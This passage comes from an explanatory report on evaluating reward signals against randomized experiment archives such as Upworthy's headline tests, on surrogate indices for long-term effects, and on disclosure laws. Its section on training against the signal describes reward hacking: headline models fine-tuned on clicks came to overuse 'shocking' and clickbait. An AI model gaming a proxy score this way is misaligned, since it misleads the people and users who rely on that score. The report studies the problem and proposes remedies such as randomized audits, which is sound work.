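Here n is the number of people in the pilot, c the cost per person, N the number of users who would get the change, and ℓ the loss per user from a wrong decision. The probability refers to the estimate that combines the pilot with the calibrated prediction. In a hypothetical example, a million users would get the change, a wrong decision costs 1 cent per user, and the pilot costs 5 cents per person.

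| People in pilot | Chance of a serious error | Cost of pilot | Expected loss from errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | $0 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| 10,000 | 15% | $500 | $1,500 | $2,000 |
| 40,000 | 12% | $2,000 | $1,200 | $3,200 |

A team facing a new kind of intervention doesn't know the 30%, but it can still use the formula to see that a pilot should be larger when mistakes would do more harm or when the change is unlike those in the archive. The team can also use the pilot to correct the prediction, because the average gap between the pilot's outcomes and the calibrated predictions estimates the bias.

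### Training a model against the signal

A reward model may rank human-written options well and still fail on options that a language model writes to score highly on it. Suppose the headlines in an archive never contain more than one exaggerated word, and one such word raises the click rate from 1.0% to 1.1%. A reward model can fit these data perfectly by adding 0.1 percentage points per exaggerated word. It then predicts a click rate of 1.4% for a headline with four, but readers may find that headline ridiculous and click only 0.8% of the time. The archive can't reveal this error because it has no such headlines, and a language model trained to get high scores will write many of them.

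This is called reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a systemic vulnerability of training on human feedback.

In *Why it Works*, Wang, Sudhir and Zhou (2025) aimed to reduce the problem in marketing content. *From What Works to Why It Works* reports that ordinary fine-tuning on the outcomes of headline tests raised the share of generated headlines containing "shocking" from 0.7% to 43.7%, increased other exaggerated language and narrowed the vocabulary. In *Engaging Content, Not Clickbait*, Sudhir (2026) adds that clickbait phrases became 10 to 25 times as common, while less common words almost disappeared.

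The fine-tuning method, DPO, has no separate reward model to exploit, but it can amplify a pattern in the same way because it makes the language model more likely to write whatever distinguishes winning headlines from losing ones. The word "shocking" may have helped a few headlines about truly shocking events, but nothing in the pairs would train the model to use it only for those.

The proposed remedy, knowledge-guided fine-tuning, gives the model a list of reasons why headlines succeed, such as a curiosity gap or a clear protagonist. The method builds the list from the tests themselves:

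1. A language model reads small batches of headline pairs and proposes reasons why the winners won.
2. The method keeps a reason only if it improves the generated headlines across the training data.
3. A search picks the best combination of reasons.
4. The headline model then trains on the test results with this list in its input.

DPO already has a setting that limits how far the model can move from its starting point. The list is meant to influence the direction it moves.

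Human evaluators preferred the knowledge-guided headlines 38% of the time and the ordinary fine-tuned ones 31.5% of the time. If the remaining 30.5% were ties, the knowledge-guided headlines won 55% of the comparisons that had a winner. The knowledge-guided method also reduced clickbait and exaggeration without being instructed to. Penalising clickbait directly did not improve results on every measure.

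This evaluation is weak evidence about clicks. Upworthy's tests ended in 2015, so its readers never saw the generated headlines. Sudhir reports much better engagement using only a quarter of the tests, but measures performance by a "catchiness" score, apparently from a learned model. If that model was trained on the same archive, it may reward the same exaggeration the headline model picked up. The human evaluators don't have this problem, but they gave opinions, which were a poor guide to clicks in the survey by Ye and colleagues. The method clearly reduces the visible symptoms of reward hacking, but only a new randomized test could show whether it gets more clicks than ordinary fine-tuning, or whether "shocking" headlines put readers off.

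*PushGen* (2025), a system that writes phone notifications for videos, takes a more cautious approach. Naming a celebrity or giving a specific number often raises clicks a lot, so a model trained to maximise clicks might invent such details. *PushGen* therefore trains its writing model on examples and uses the reward model only to choose among the drafts. This still favours drafts that the reward model overrates, but it can't produce anything the writing model would not have written already. It isn't completely safe, because in the persuasion experiments described earlier, choosing replies by reward score made the Llama models less accurate.

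### Archives in the training data

Many language models were probably trained on parts of the public archives. A model that has memorized which headline won can score well even if it can't predict how new headlines will perform. This is especially likely with Upworthy's archive because Upworthy published only the winning headlines on its site, so a model could score well by picking the more familiar headline.

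Persson and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini to complete headlines from the archive and scored each completion by its F1, which measures how many words it shares with the true ending. If the completion and the true ending each have eight words and share one, the F1 is 0.125. The average was 0.093, and no completion scored above 0.5. One shared "the" or "to" is enough to produce a score near the average.

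Jung and An's check also tested whether the publication of winners mattered, because their 600 headlines were the winner and the loser from each of 300 tests. Before training on clicks, the 8B model got the next word right 27.8% of the time when given the first half of a headline, but on average it reproduced only 4.6% of the missing words before its first mistake. It completed winners no better than losers, and training on clicks didn't noticeably improve its recall.

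The model completed one of 600 headlines exactly, so the 95% interval for the share of headlines it can recite runs up to 0.93%. Even if the model always picked correctly when it could recite either headline in a pair, this would add less than one point to its pair accuracy, so word-for-word recall can't explain the trained model's results.

Other kinds of memory might still inflate a model's score. A language model may assign a higher probability to a published headline than to an unpublished one, even if it can't complete either from memory. Jung and An point out that a model might learn to use such traces during fine-tuning. The model's accuracy of 53.7% before fine-tuning shows that prompting makes little use of them, but training might make more. A model's training data may also include research on the archive, such as the finding that questions lower click rates. That finding is true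 of Upworthy's readers, but the accuracy of a model that had learned it would overstate how well the model can predict the behaviour of an audience that nobody has studied.

Neither study tested whether a model remembers click counts. The most convincing way to rule this out is to test the model on experiments that were still unpublished when its training data ended, as Ashokkumar and colleagues did with some of their survey experiments. Current language models can't be tested this way on the Upworthy archive, because it was published in 2021.

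### Outcomes that go missing after deployment

Under Schultzberg's rule for skipping experiments, the customer-support team runs an experiment only when the reward effect is between about −3.0 and +2.9 points. It ships changes with effects above that range based on the reward signal alone, so it no longer learns how they affect users. Schultzberg proves that the remaining experiments are compatible with any share of these untested changes being harmful, from none to all.

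Reward hacking is most likely to do damage in this region. Developers, or a model trained on the score, may find changes that raise the score a lot without helping users. A milder version can occur when people revise a change until it just clears the threshold, so that many of the shipped changes are the riskiest the rule allows.

The team can remedy this with a randomized audit, running experiments on a random sample of the changes it would otherwise ship untested. Because the sample is random, its results represent all of those changes. The audit need not delay a launch, since the team can ship a change while keeping a small group of users on the old version.

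Suppose the support team would ship 20 changes a month and audits eight of them. Its model predicts that shipped changes improve the outcome by 0.38 points on average. Audited results differ from their predictions because true effects scatter around the predictions with a standard deviation of 0.216 points and each experiment has a standard error of 0.3 points. The difference therefore has a standard deviation of √(0.216² + 0.3²) = 0.37 points, and the average of eight differences has a standard error of 0.37 / √8 = 0.13. If the signal deteriorates and the true average gain falls to 0.10 points, the shortfall of 0.28 is about 2.1 standard errors after one month and 3.7 after three.

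Schultzberg simulated a similar failure. In the simulation, a team considered 150 changes per round and had set a 10% limit on the share of shipped changes that had no benefit or did harm. From the seventh round, improving the true score beyond 2 points made the real outcome worse. The team kept shipping about 19 changes per round, and 31% of them had no benefit or did harm. A statistical monitor that used only the ordinary experiments detected the problem in just 1.7% of runs, because few of the affected changes fell in the range that the team still tested.

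When the team audited 40% of the changes it would have shipped, the same monitor detected the failure in 96% of runs, typically after 3.5 rounds. The team then went back to testing everything, which reduced the bad changes shipped after the failure from 59 to 23 per run. Using the audit results to update the rule regularly, without a separate alarm, reduced them only to 31. After the failure, no rule based on the score alone could have met the 10% limit, since even the safest score carried a 21% risk.

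The monitor must allow for repeated checks, or it will eventually raise a false alarm by chance. A lower audit rate means less work but slower detection of a failure, and Schultzberg leaves the best rate an open question. The team may also want to audit some of the changes it would drop, to find out whether the signal is leading it to reject good ones.

An archive already has such a gap if the company tested only changes that had passed an earlier screen. Schultzberg corrects for this by modeling the missing changes, but the correction requires knowing the old screening rule, which the company may not have recorded.

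### What needs a new experiment

Before using a signal, an evaluator can leave a format or period out of training, run a recall check, and count how often the words a trained model uses most appear in the archive. Such a count would have revealed the rise of "shocking" without any testing on readers. These checks can give a team reason to reject a signal, but they can't show how people will respond to a change that works in a new way or to text unlike anything in the archive.

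A publisher could investigate several of these questions with one experiment on new stories, whose results the language model could not have seen in training. For each story, the publisher would randomly assign readers to one of three headlines: the editor's first choice, whichever of the editor's drafts the signal scores highest, or one written by a model trained against the signal. If the highest-scoring draft beat the editor's first choice but the generated headline did worse than both, the publisher should use the signal to choose headlines but not to train a model to write them.

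If each headline got as much traffic as in Upworthy's 417 question tests, an experiment on about 400 stories would have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 0.07 points between two of the three groups. If the publisher then adopted the signal, it could keep running the experiment on a random share of stories as an audit.

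## Which outcomes, people and interventions do public archives leave out?

Another headline experiment would add new stories, but it would still count clicks by the readers of one site. Other public archives are similarly narrow. Most record one quick reaction to one output, from the person who received it.

### What each kind of archive records

| Archive | What chance assigned | Outcome | Time to outcome | People and language | Can a model read the content? | Data |
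|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upworthy | Headline, image, excerpt | Click | Same session | Readers of a US site; English | Text only | Totals per version |
| Open Bandit | Fashion items | Click | Same visit | Shoppers in Japan | No, mostly codes | Each impression |
| KuaiRand | Short videos | Watch time, likes, other reactions | Seconds to minutes | Heavy users of a Chinese app | Captions only | Individual |
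| Hillstrom emails | Email or none | Visits, purchases, spending | Two weeks | A retailer's customers | No | Individual |
| TESS surveys | Mostly texts | Stated attitudes | Minutes | Americans; English | Usually | Individual |
| Gym and flu megastudies | Programmes, text messages | Gym visits, vaccination | Weeks | Americans; English | Flu messages yes, gym programmes as descriptions | Individual (gym), totals (flu) |
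| Job-training trials | Offer of work or training | Employment, earnings | Years | US workers and jobseekers | No text to score | Individual |
| Arena | Pair of chatbots | Preferred answer | Right after reading | Site visitors; English and other languages | Yes | Individual |
| Persuasion trials | Chatbot and its instructions | Change in belief | Right after the conversation | British adults; English | Yes | Individual |

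Public archives rarely include both long-term outcomes and the text that participants read. The job-training trials follow people for years but contain no text for a reward model to score. Trials that do include the text stop measuring outcomes within weeks, and usually within minutes.

Most of the readable text is in English. The main exceptions are KuaiRand's captions and some of Arena's conversations. A good result on Upworthy is therefore weak evidence about how readers of Hindi or Arabic headlines would respond.

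None of these archives shows whether people were later glad about what they had clicked, watched or preferred. KuaiRand records "hate" reactions, but a viewer who enjoys an evening of videos and regrets it the next morning leaves only positive reactions. A few chatbot trials have measured people's loneliness over weeks, but they compared too few versions of the chatbot to test a reward signal.

Public archives also leave out AI agents, which carry out a task through many actions. The weighting methods used for advertising logs would work poorly for agents, because few logged runs would match a new policy at every step. If a logging system chose at random between two actions at each of ten steps, a policy with a fixed choice at each step would match, on average, only one logged run in 2¹⁰ = 1,024. An archive of agents would probably have to assign whole agents at random and record how the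 task turned out.

The archives also record effects only on the person who received the output. If a chatbot drafts a complaint to a neighbour, the user may rate the draft highly while the neighbour takes offence. Measuring the effect on neighbours would require sending them randomly chosen drafts and recording how they respond.

Short experiments miss even some of a service's own users, mainly those who visit rarely. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) calls this activity bias. Suppose a service has 1,000 daily users and 1,000 who visit once every four weeks. A one-week test reaches all the daily users but only about 250 of the others, so daily users make up about 80% of the sample. If a change helps daily users by 2 points and harms occasional users by 3, its average effect on all users is −0.5 points, but the test would show about 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 ×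 (−3) = +1.0 points.

### Predicting long-term effects from short experiments

Sigerson and colleagues summarise a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Experiments on these platforms typically last three days to three months, but the companies care about results over a quarter or a year. One way to predict these longer-term results is to combine several short-term outcomes into a surrogate index.

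Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, which first circulated as a working paper in 2019, combine two datasets. The experiment shows who got the treatment and what happened to them soon afterwards. A separate set of records shows short-term and long-term outcomes but not who was treated. From these records, researchers learn the index:

μ(s, x) = mean long-term outcome among people with short-term outcomes s and characteristics x

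The estimated long-term effect is the treatment's effect on this index. For example, suppose smaller classes raise maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. In older records, each extra maths point predicts a graduation rate 0.5 percentage points higher, and each reading point predicts 0.3. The estimated effect on the graduation rate is 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.3 = 2.6 percentage points.

Random assignment justifies the estimated effects on test scores. Inferring the long-term effect from those estimates depends on surrogacy and comparability, two conditions that Persson and colleagues later adapted to language models. Surrogacy fails if small classes also improve skills that the tests miss. Researchers can't test for this failure with these two datasets alone, because neither contains both the treatment and the long-term outcome.

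Athey and colleagues checked the method on a job-training experiment at four sites in California. They set aside the long-term outcomes from Riverside and the treatment assignments from the other three sites, then tried to recover Riverside's nine-year effect. Six quarters of employment data were enough to estimate an effect on mean employment close to the measured one, with a standard error 35% smaller. Reducing the standard error that much would normally take a sample about 2.4 times as large, but the standard error doesn't account for the risk that the surrogacy assumption is false. Athey and colleagues propose building a library of indices that have reproduced long-term effects in several studies.

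*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) tested a simple surrogate index on 200 Netflix experiments with 1,098 test arms. The index used 14 days of data on an outcome to predict its daily average over 63 days. If Netflix launched only changes with a significant positive effect, decisions based on the index would have matched those based on the full 63 days about 95% of the time.

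The 95% agreement needs a baseline, because most arms don't qualify for launch. Of the arms that qualified on the index, 79% also qualified on the 63-day results, and the index identified 65% of all the arms that qualified on those results. Together, these figures imply that only about 10% of arms qualified on the 63-day results. A rule that never launched anything would therefore have agreed with those results about 90% of the time.

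Still, the index never recommended a change whose measured 63-day effect was significantly negative. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a team could make up for the missed launches by running about 53% more experiments, which shorter tests might allow. But the first 14 days make up 22% of the 63-day average, so some agreement between the index and the 63-day result was built in. Two months is also a short period for a subscription business.

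*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compares an index that predicts long-term value from early data with 18 months of revenue. After the first month, the effects estimated with the index were indistinguishable from those based on the full 18 months. A policy trained on the index did better than the company's existing policy, but one trained directly on one to six months of revenue did not detectably outperform it.

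### When short-term and long-term effects disagree

Most of the workshop's participants thought that effects rarely change sign over time, and that the published literature exaggerates how often they do because reversals are interesting. Sigerson and colleagues cite a Microsoft report that found no experiment whose effect was significant in one direction and later became significant in the other.

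The known exceptions are especially relevant to reward models because several involve content quality. Facebook removed some quality terms from the feed-ranking formula for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active by most measures, with impressions up by about 0.4%, but after two years they were less active. Removing the terms against clickbait and "adsfarm" content had the biggest impact. At YouTube, lowering the rank of "trashy" and tabloid-style videos reduced watch time by 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months watch time had risen above the comparison group's. In both cases, a reward model trained on a few weeks of activity would have learned the wrong sign of the long-term effect.

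Effects can also change greatly in size over time. At Pinterest, a badge on the app raised the number of daily users by 7% at first and by 2.5% later. In an experiment at the music service Pandora, the effects of changing the number of ads could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months.

Learning an index from ordinary usage records adds confounding. People with more free time use a service more this week and are also more likely to be using it next year. Unless the index adjusts for free time, it will overstate the effect of this week's activity on next year's use. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) shows how such confounding can cause long-term effects to be overestimated. The workshop's participants preferred to learn indices from past experiments, but few companies have enough long-running experiments.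 Teams also tend to stop experiments with very large effects early, so the long-running ones are unrepresentative.

Even an index learned from experiments can fail when a team starts to optimise for it. In one participant's example, activity on day 7 might predict activity on day 60 in past experiments, but a team could raise day-7 activity by sending a notification every seven days, without making anyone more likely to stay.

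### Two sets of assumptions

A reward signal adds another prediction, from its score to the short-term outcome. Persson and colleagues point out that the assumptions then compound. For example, the score must capture a change's whole effect on clicks, and clicks must capture its whole effect on use of the service a year later. Both relations must also stay the same for the new change.

Two fairly strong relations don't guarantee a useful combination. Suppose that, across experiments, reward effects have a correlation r₁ with effects on clicks, and effects on clicks have a correlation r₂ with effects on later use. The correlation between reward effects and effects on later use can then lie anywhere in the range

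r₁ × r₂ ± √[(1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)]

If both correlations are 0.7, the range is 0.49 ± 0.51, or −0.02 to 1.00. The value is 0.49 if the errors in the two predictions are unrelated. The low end is possible if the score rewards something besides clicks, such as exaggeration, that drives readers away later. If both correlations are 0.9, the range narrows to 0.62 to 1.00. An evaluator can avoid relying on this range by comparing reward effects directly with long-term effects, but only if an archive contains both.

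### What private collections show

Companies have far more experiments than the public archives contain. Sigerson and colleagues cite a figure of about 100,000 tests a year at Microsoft alone, roughly three times the number in the Upworthy archive. Some companies already use their collections to choose what to optimise. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how Netflix used 123 past tests to compare its existing decision metric with a new one. Netflix adopted the new metric and had computed it for 257 tests by the time of the paper.

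Hut and Masoero's simulation of 67 marketing tests shows how much depends on details that outsiders can't see. It got the sign right in 70% of tests and matched 41% of launch decisions when every simulated customer saw both versions. The 41% has a standard error of 6 points, so it is not clearly above the 33% expected by chance. When different simulated customers saw each version, agreement on launch decisions fell to exactly 33%.

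Hut and Masoero don't name the language model, which they ran on an internal platform. They also don't explain how they chose the 16 tests on which calibration cut the squared error about 77-fold. An outsider with the real effects and standard errors from those 16 tests could quickly calculate whether the calibrated simulation did better than predicting zero effect. Testing another model would also require the marketing designs and some form of the real customers' profiles.

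Hut and Masoero add that using a simulation to decide which experiments to run could create a new gap in the record. If the simulation represents infrequent customers badly, a company may reject changes that would have helped those customers and never measure the effect.

*Let AI Entertain You* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes a reward model used at Nextdoor, a social network for neighbourhoods. Nextdoor emails users a post that might interest them, and had always used the first few words of the post as the subject line. In one test, a subject line written by ChatGPT got 56% as many clicks as the original words. Better prompts did not help much, and several pilot experiments found no significant improvement from ChatGPT's lines.

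The researchers then trained a reward model on pairs of subject lines from these experiments, labelled by which one got the higher click rate. For each post, the model chose between ChatGPT's line and the original words. This raised sessions by 1% and weekly active users by 0.4%. The rise in weekly users is a rare sign that a reward model trained on clicks also improved a somewhat slower outcome.

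The result supports using a reward signal to choose among drafts, but not training a model to score highly on it. Outsiders would need the subject lines and their click counts to find out whether a simple text classifier or a newer LLM judge would have chosen equally well.

### Why companies withhold tests

Privacy concerns make some experimental data harder to publish than others. Upworthy could publish total clicks for each headline without identifying readers. But chatbot conversations may contain names, illnesses or details of a dispute, and removing this information could also remove what made an answer good or bad.

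Publishing a test can also reveal how a product works and what a company plans to change. Kuaishou withheld even the rate at which it inserted random videos, for commercial reasons.

Publishing tests also creates legal risk, because a test can show what a company knew about a harm and when. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) reports that Meta has agreed, subject to court approval, to a multi-billion-dollar settlement of claims that it harmed young users. A company facing such claims has little reason to publish an experiment showing that a profitable feature made teenagers worse off. The one-month result on Facebook's quality terms comes from an internal document now held in the FBArchive collection.

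Preparing an archive takes work, too. Matias says that neither the Upworthy archive nor the re-analysis after its randomization fault had any funding.

### What disclosure laws require

Minnesota has a law that directly covers experiments. Minnesota Statutes' *Transparency Requirements for Social Media Platforms* (2025) tell social media platforms to post a description of every product experiment on 1,000 or more users, including the conditions and certain results. The required results concern how much users viewed or engaged with three kinds of content:

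- content that users indicate is high or low quality
- content that does or doesn't match users' stated preferences
- content that violates the platform's policies

This could reveal reversals like the one at Facebook, but a platform could comply without publishing anything that could be used to test a reward signal. The clause doesn't require platforms to publish the texts or images that people saw, the size of each group, standard errors or individual data. The Minnesota Legislature's *Definitions* narrows the requirement further. A "user" is a person located in Minnesota, so an experiment run entirely on people elsewhere doesn't count. The definitions also exclude search providers, email services, and shops and streaming services whose content doesn't come from users. Most chatbots would probably fall outside the law, since it covers services where people share content with one another.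 The law doesn't define "product experiment".

The disclosure rules took effect on July 1, 2025. The trade association NetChoice sued the same day, arguing that the law compels speech and violates the First Amendment (MLex, *NetChoice sues Minnesota over social media disclosure law*, 2025). Starting July 1, 2027, a later act will also require platforms to explain how they estimate users' ages, but it leaves the wording on experiments unchanged (Minnesota Legislature, *Chapter 111--H.F.No. 4138*).

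Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to give vetted researchers access to data for studying systemic risks, such as threats to elections or children. The threshold is about 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), the European Commission added ChatGPT to the list of very large search engines in August 2026, and Reddit and Roblox to the list of platforms. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) notes that ChatGPT counts as a search engine because the law has no category for very large AI services.

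A researcher could now, in principle, ask OpenAI for the results of ChatGPT experiments that bear on a systemic risk, but the request may run into a dispute over what the law covers. *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) finds that neither the Act nor its detailed rules define "data", and that platforms interpret the term narrowly to mean predefined, aggregated and anonymized datasets. Even a successful request would give access only to particular researchers and would not create a public archive.

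The Act also makes these companies publish yearly risk assessments and independent audits. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, describe the documents as long, legalistic and hard to understand. The documents cover how companies assess and manage risks, rather than listing experiments and their effects.

Other platform data has also become harder to get. Boutopoulou notes that Twitter, now X, ended free research access to its data in 2023, and that Meta closed its transparency tool CrowdTangle in 2024. Researchers mainly used these services to study posts and reactions, so restoring them would not supply random assignments.

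### What a new archive should contain

Existing archives show which details evaluators miss most.

| What to record | Fault in an existing archive |
|---|---|
| The unit of assignment, every option's probability and the observed split over time | A suspected caching fault affected 22% of Upworthy's tests, and KuaiRand omits its insertion rate |
| Everything people saw, including images and layout | Upworthy's image files and Hillstrom's emails are missing |
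| Who was assigned a version and who actually saw it | Upworthy counted readers who never scrolled to the headline |
| The planned length of each test and the reason it ended | Upworthy's editors stopped tests when they were satisfied |
| Every test in a stated period, and the rule for choosing what to test | Nudges in journals had about six times the average effect of those in government trials |
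| Outcomes by broad groups, such as language and frequency of use | Upworthy has only totals, and KuaiRand keeps only frequent viewers |
| A later outcome and a question about regret, for a random sample | Upworthy can't show whether readers enjoyed the article or came back |
| A sealed set of tests that nobody has published | All of Upworthy's tests are public, so newer language models may have seen them in training |
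| A log of corrections, with each version of the data | Two releases of Criteo's uplift data give very different effects |

Experiments that follow people for longer need many participants, mainly because the effects are small. Suppose 30% of people still use a service after three months and a change to the service raises this by 1 percentage point. An experiment needs about 33,000 people per version for an 80% chance of detecting that increase at the 5% significance level. A hundred such experiments with two versions each would need 6.6 million people, which is feasible for a large platform but not for most publishers or university researchers.

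A company that can't release its conversations could still let outsiders test reward models on them. Researchers would submit a model, and the company would run it on the conversations from both versions in each experiment, then publish the reward effects beside the measured effects and their standard errors. Outsiders could then calculate any measure that uses only the average effects, including the comparison with predicting zero effect. They would still have to trust the company's randomization and its choice of tests, and an independent auditor would need the original assignment records to check these.
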